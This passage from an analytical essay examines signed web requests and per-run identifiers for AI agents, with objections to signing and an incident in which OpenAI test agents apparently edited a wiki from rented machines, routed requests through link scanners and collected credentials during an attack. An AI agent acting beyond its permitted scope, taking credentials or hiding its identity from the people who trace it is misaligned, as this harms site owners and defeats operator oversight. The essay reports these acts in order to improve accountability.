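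Other companies have since started signing requests, often for only part of their traffic. In May 2026, Google published guidance on checking signatures from Google-Agent, which fetches pages for users. Google signs only some of these requests, and Search Engine Journal's *Google Testing Web Bot Auth To Verify AI Agent Requests* reports that Google advises sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses, reverse DNS and user-agent strings. Amazon uses a single key to sign all browser traffic from Bedrock AgentCore, its service for running agents. A site can therefore recognise the service but not the customer using it, much as with an ordinary cloud IP address. Rijo reports that Amazon plans to give customers their own keys.

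Meta began signing some requests from its personal agent, Muse, around 12 October, without announcing it. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the security company DataDome noticed the change but found few signed requests. Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026) reports that DataDome recorded 29.1 million requests from Muse between 22 September and 3 October, before the signing began. In a sample, 99.3% came from cloud and content-delivery networks, so the IP address alone would seldom have identified a particular user.

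Cloudflare and Akamai, which handle traffic for many websites, check signatures for their customers. Visa and Mastercard have built payment schemes for shopping agents on the same method. The IETF group adopted the draft on 1 September 2026, but it is not yet a standard and may change.

Agents that run on people's own computers are harder to verify. Search Engine Journal's *Complete Crawler List For AI User-Agents (Nov 2026)* (2026) notes that sites can't use Anthropic's address lists to verify requests from Claude Code, the company's programming agent, when it runs on a user's device. Sites can sometimes recognise such agents by how they fetch pages. *Developer Experience with AI Coding Agents* (2026) compares how nine coding agents fetch documentation. Some use a full browser, others use a simple download tool, and one sends a Chrome-style user-agent string but doesn't load pages as Chrome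 would. These patterns may help narrow down which agent made a request, but any other program built with the same tools could produce them.

### Identifiers for a run or an agent

A signature normally identifies an operator or a platform. Users direct what Cloudflare calls "signed agents", but the platform providing the browser signs the agents' requests (Cloudflare's *The age of agents*). An investigator needs something more specific to find the run behind a request.

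In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan and co-authors (2024) propose giving an identifier to each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. They compare this to an identifier for a particular Boeing 747, which distinguishes that aircraft from all others and can also lead to information about 747s in general, such as a known fault. They think identifiers are most justified where an AI system can have a large effect, for example by making payments or contacting people.

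*Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) describes identifiers that would link an action to the agent, its user, its developer and whoever deployed it. An "agent card" could hold further details. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), by Chan and others, concentrates on how people could use an identifier after something goes wrong, both to find information about the incident and to stop the agent causing harm without stopping every other agent. An operating system similarly uses a process number to shut down one faulty program.

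A website can record an agent's identifier without knowing what it refers to. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes local identifiers, which have meaning only inside one organisation, from global ones that anyone on the internet can use, and suggests linking the two. Suppose an agent sends the global identifier "agents.example/7f3a" with its request for hospital-bed figures. The site saves it and later reports it to the operator, who looks up 7f3a in its own records, finds run 88,214 and opens the transcript. Because the identifier is designed for matching records, investigators would not have to rely on the agent having used a string as rare as "heron-4417", or work out whether the two clocks agreed.

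The current signature draft could carry such an identifier, because it lets an agent add header fields and sign them. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes signed fields for the agent's model and version, the user it represents and its purpose. A website could use the model field to attribute activity to a particular model, which it can rarely do otherwise. However, the signature would prove only that the operator had made the claim. An operator could run GLM and sign a statement that the model was Claude. The site would then misidentify the model, but the signature would be good evidence of which operator had made the false claim.

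Cloudflare already offers a "Hashed User ID", which falls between an operator's signature and an identifier for each run. It lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent (Rijo, 2026, *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*). A hash is a code computed from other data, here presumably the user's account, that is hard to turn back into the original. On 5 November, in *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), Cloudflare argued that agents hide the users behind them from websites. Biometric Update's *Cloudflare, Tools for Humanity propose identity framework for AI agent access* retells its example of Ezra, an assistant who runs errands for four clients. If one client tries to guess passwords at a bank through Ezra, the bank can only ban Ezra, which locks out the other three.

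This would work well for consumer products, where one account usually belongs to one person. It would be less useful for a developer's tests, because if OpenAI ran thousands of agents from one internal account, the agents might all have the same code.

### Would signing have identified the wiki agents?

OpenAI would first have had to sign the traffic from its internal runs. Companies sign their products' requests partly so that websites will accept those requests, but this is a weak reason to sign requests from an agent in a test. Signing would have done little to help trace the page fetches on DseWiki, because they already came from OpenAI's published addresses, but it could have helped a lot with the edits, which came mostly from rented Azure machines.

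If OpenAI had signed its own tests and its customers' requests with the same key, the researchers still could not have told whether OpenAI or a customer was running the agents. Meunier and Major recommend separate keys, in separate directories, for agents that an operator wants to tell apart. With a key used only for internal tests, the researchers could have told on the first day who was running the agents. An identifier for each run would also have given them something to count in place of the 3,700 invented names.

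The wiki would then have had to keep the signatures, but its old software would have ignored the extra header fields. It could have saved them without checking them when the requests arrived. If the server had saved these fields and the signed parts of each request, the researchers could have checked the signatures in August, comparing their start and expiry times with the time in the log. They would have needed the public key from May or June, which OpenAI might have replaced by August, so somebody would have had to save that too.

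Saved signatures might have authenticated the messages. When an agent edited a wiki through a page-fetching request, the web address contained the new text, so a signature over the full address would have covered that text. A signature over the site's name alone would have proved only that the signer had sent some request to the wiki at about that time. A wiki that publishes its logs would need to withhold signatures until they expired, or visitors could copy and reuse them.

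An agent that is breaking its operator's rules might not sign its requests, or might misuse the signing key. OpenAI's agents collected credentials during the Hugging Face attack, so storing a key where such agents could reach it would be unwise. A developer could instead sign requests at a gateway that all its agents' web traffic must pass through, though this is more work because the gateway would have to decrypt each request before signing it.

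### Would it have worked through a relay?

When an agent asks urlquery.net to open a page, the agent's signature is on its request to the scanner, but not on the new request that the scanner sends to the target. If the scanner copied the signature onto the new request, the target's check would fail, because the agent signed the scanner's domain name, not the target's. If the scanner signed its own requests, the target could verify that they came from the scanner, but the target's log probably shows that already.

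Meunier and Major give an example in which the agent's signature and the relay's both reach the target. The agent signs a request meant for the target and passes it to a remote browser, which forwards it with a second signature that also covers the agent's. The target can then check each signature separately. But both the agent and the relay have to support this, and link scanners and web archives were built for other purposes. The two signatures also would not prove that the agent had authorised the browser to act for it.

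The relay would benefit more from signed requests. If the agent had signed its request to the scanner, the scanner's operator could have identified the company behind the agent, even if the agent had connected from a rented machine. The scanner could then have named the verified signer in its public report. That would have given Cable and colleagues much better evidence for attributing some of their 30,000 scans than the type of data the agents wanted. The target would still have depended on the relay to keep or publish the signer's identity.

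### Objections and replies

#### Signing is voluntary

Loosemore (2026), in *Know Your Agent*, warns that some agents will sign their requests while others will use a customer's ordinary browser and look exactly like the customer. Amazon is already suing Perplexity over its browser agent Comet, which presents itself as Chrome, according to *AI Agents are Rewriting the Web's Rules of Engagement* (Srinivasan, 2026).

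Supporters reply that most agents have a reason to sign. According to slides for an IETF meeting, agents are "guilty by association" with abusive bots and need special treatment to succeed. Loosemore proposes limiting what any visitor can do, for example with spending caps and a way to undo mistakes, to protect sites even from agents without identification. These limits would reduce the damage but not help anyone trace the agent.

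The objection applies most strongly to operators who want to hide. The agents on DseWiki are a different case, because OpenAI did not intend them to write there. A developer that automatically signed all its agents' requests would leave good evidence of accidents it didn't foresee.

#### Thieves can use a stolen key

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* lists stolen identifiers as a limitation of its proposal. A stolen signing key could be particularly misleading, because investigators would reasonably trust the signature. The current draft has no way to cancel a key immediately. The operator can remove the key from its own website, but other sites that saved a copy will keep accepting it until the copy expires, which can take up to a day in the draft's example.

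Meunier and Major recommend replacing keys regularly and using short-lived signatures. A short expiry limits how long a copied signature works, but a thief with the private key can keep making new ones. Patton (2025), also of Cloudflare, doubted that the general signing standard was secure enough for this purpose. He and a colleague suggested tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that nobody could reuse it on another connection. This would not stop a thief with the key either, and would make passing an agent's signature through a relay harder.

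#### Agents and their users lose anonymity

Meunier and Major accept that signing reduces anonymity, and say that an agent that does not want to identify itself should not use the protocol. Someone who uses an agent to look up a medical condition, for example, might not want the site to recognise them next time. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use identifiers to target particular agents and their users.

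To protect privacy, the draft says a key should represent a company or a role, not a person. Cloudflare and Tools for Humanity, its partner in the November proposal, want several levels of identification so that a site can hold users responsible without identifying all of them. If an operator gives a user the same code on every site, the sites can combine their records of that person. Using a different code for each site prevents this, but an investigator who wants to follow one agent across several sites then has to ask the operator.

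#### Large companies decide which agents to trust

Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* supports signatures in principle but objects to how Cloudflare uses them. To get Cloudflare's approval, an operator has to apply, follow its policy and send enough traffic, and Cloudflare removes agents that become inactive. The post calls this both quality control and gatekeeping. A university running a small experiment might not qualify even if it signs every request correctly.

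Supporters can point out that the protocol itself needs no approval, because any site can fetch a public key and check a signature. Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) describes a dashboard where operators can track and edit their applications to its directory. This makes the process clearer, but Cloudflare still makes the decision. The directory has more than 800 entries and receives about 50 applications a week. Browserbase, which provides browsers for agents, compares a signature to a passport and acknowledges that its usefulness depends on how many partners accept it (Browserbase).

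#### Small sites have more work to do

A site that checks signatures itself has to install software, store keys and use computing time on each request. It also has to fetch keys from addresses that strangers supply, and an attacker could supply one that makes the server contact machines on its private network. Meunier and Major list precautions against this, but the owner of a hobby wiki is unlikely to follow them.

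In *Redefine Trust with Web Bot Authentication*, Akamai offers to check signatures on its own network, without adding complexity for the website. Most small sites probably have no other realistic way to get signatures checked, but this would give companies such as Akamai and Cloudflare more of the influence that worries Agent Community. For tracing, it would be simpler for standard web software to save signatures without checking them. A small site's owner would then have little extra to do unless an investigator asked for the records.
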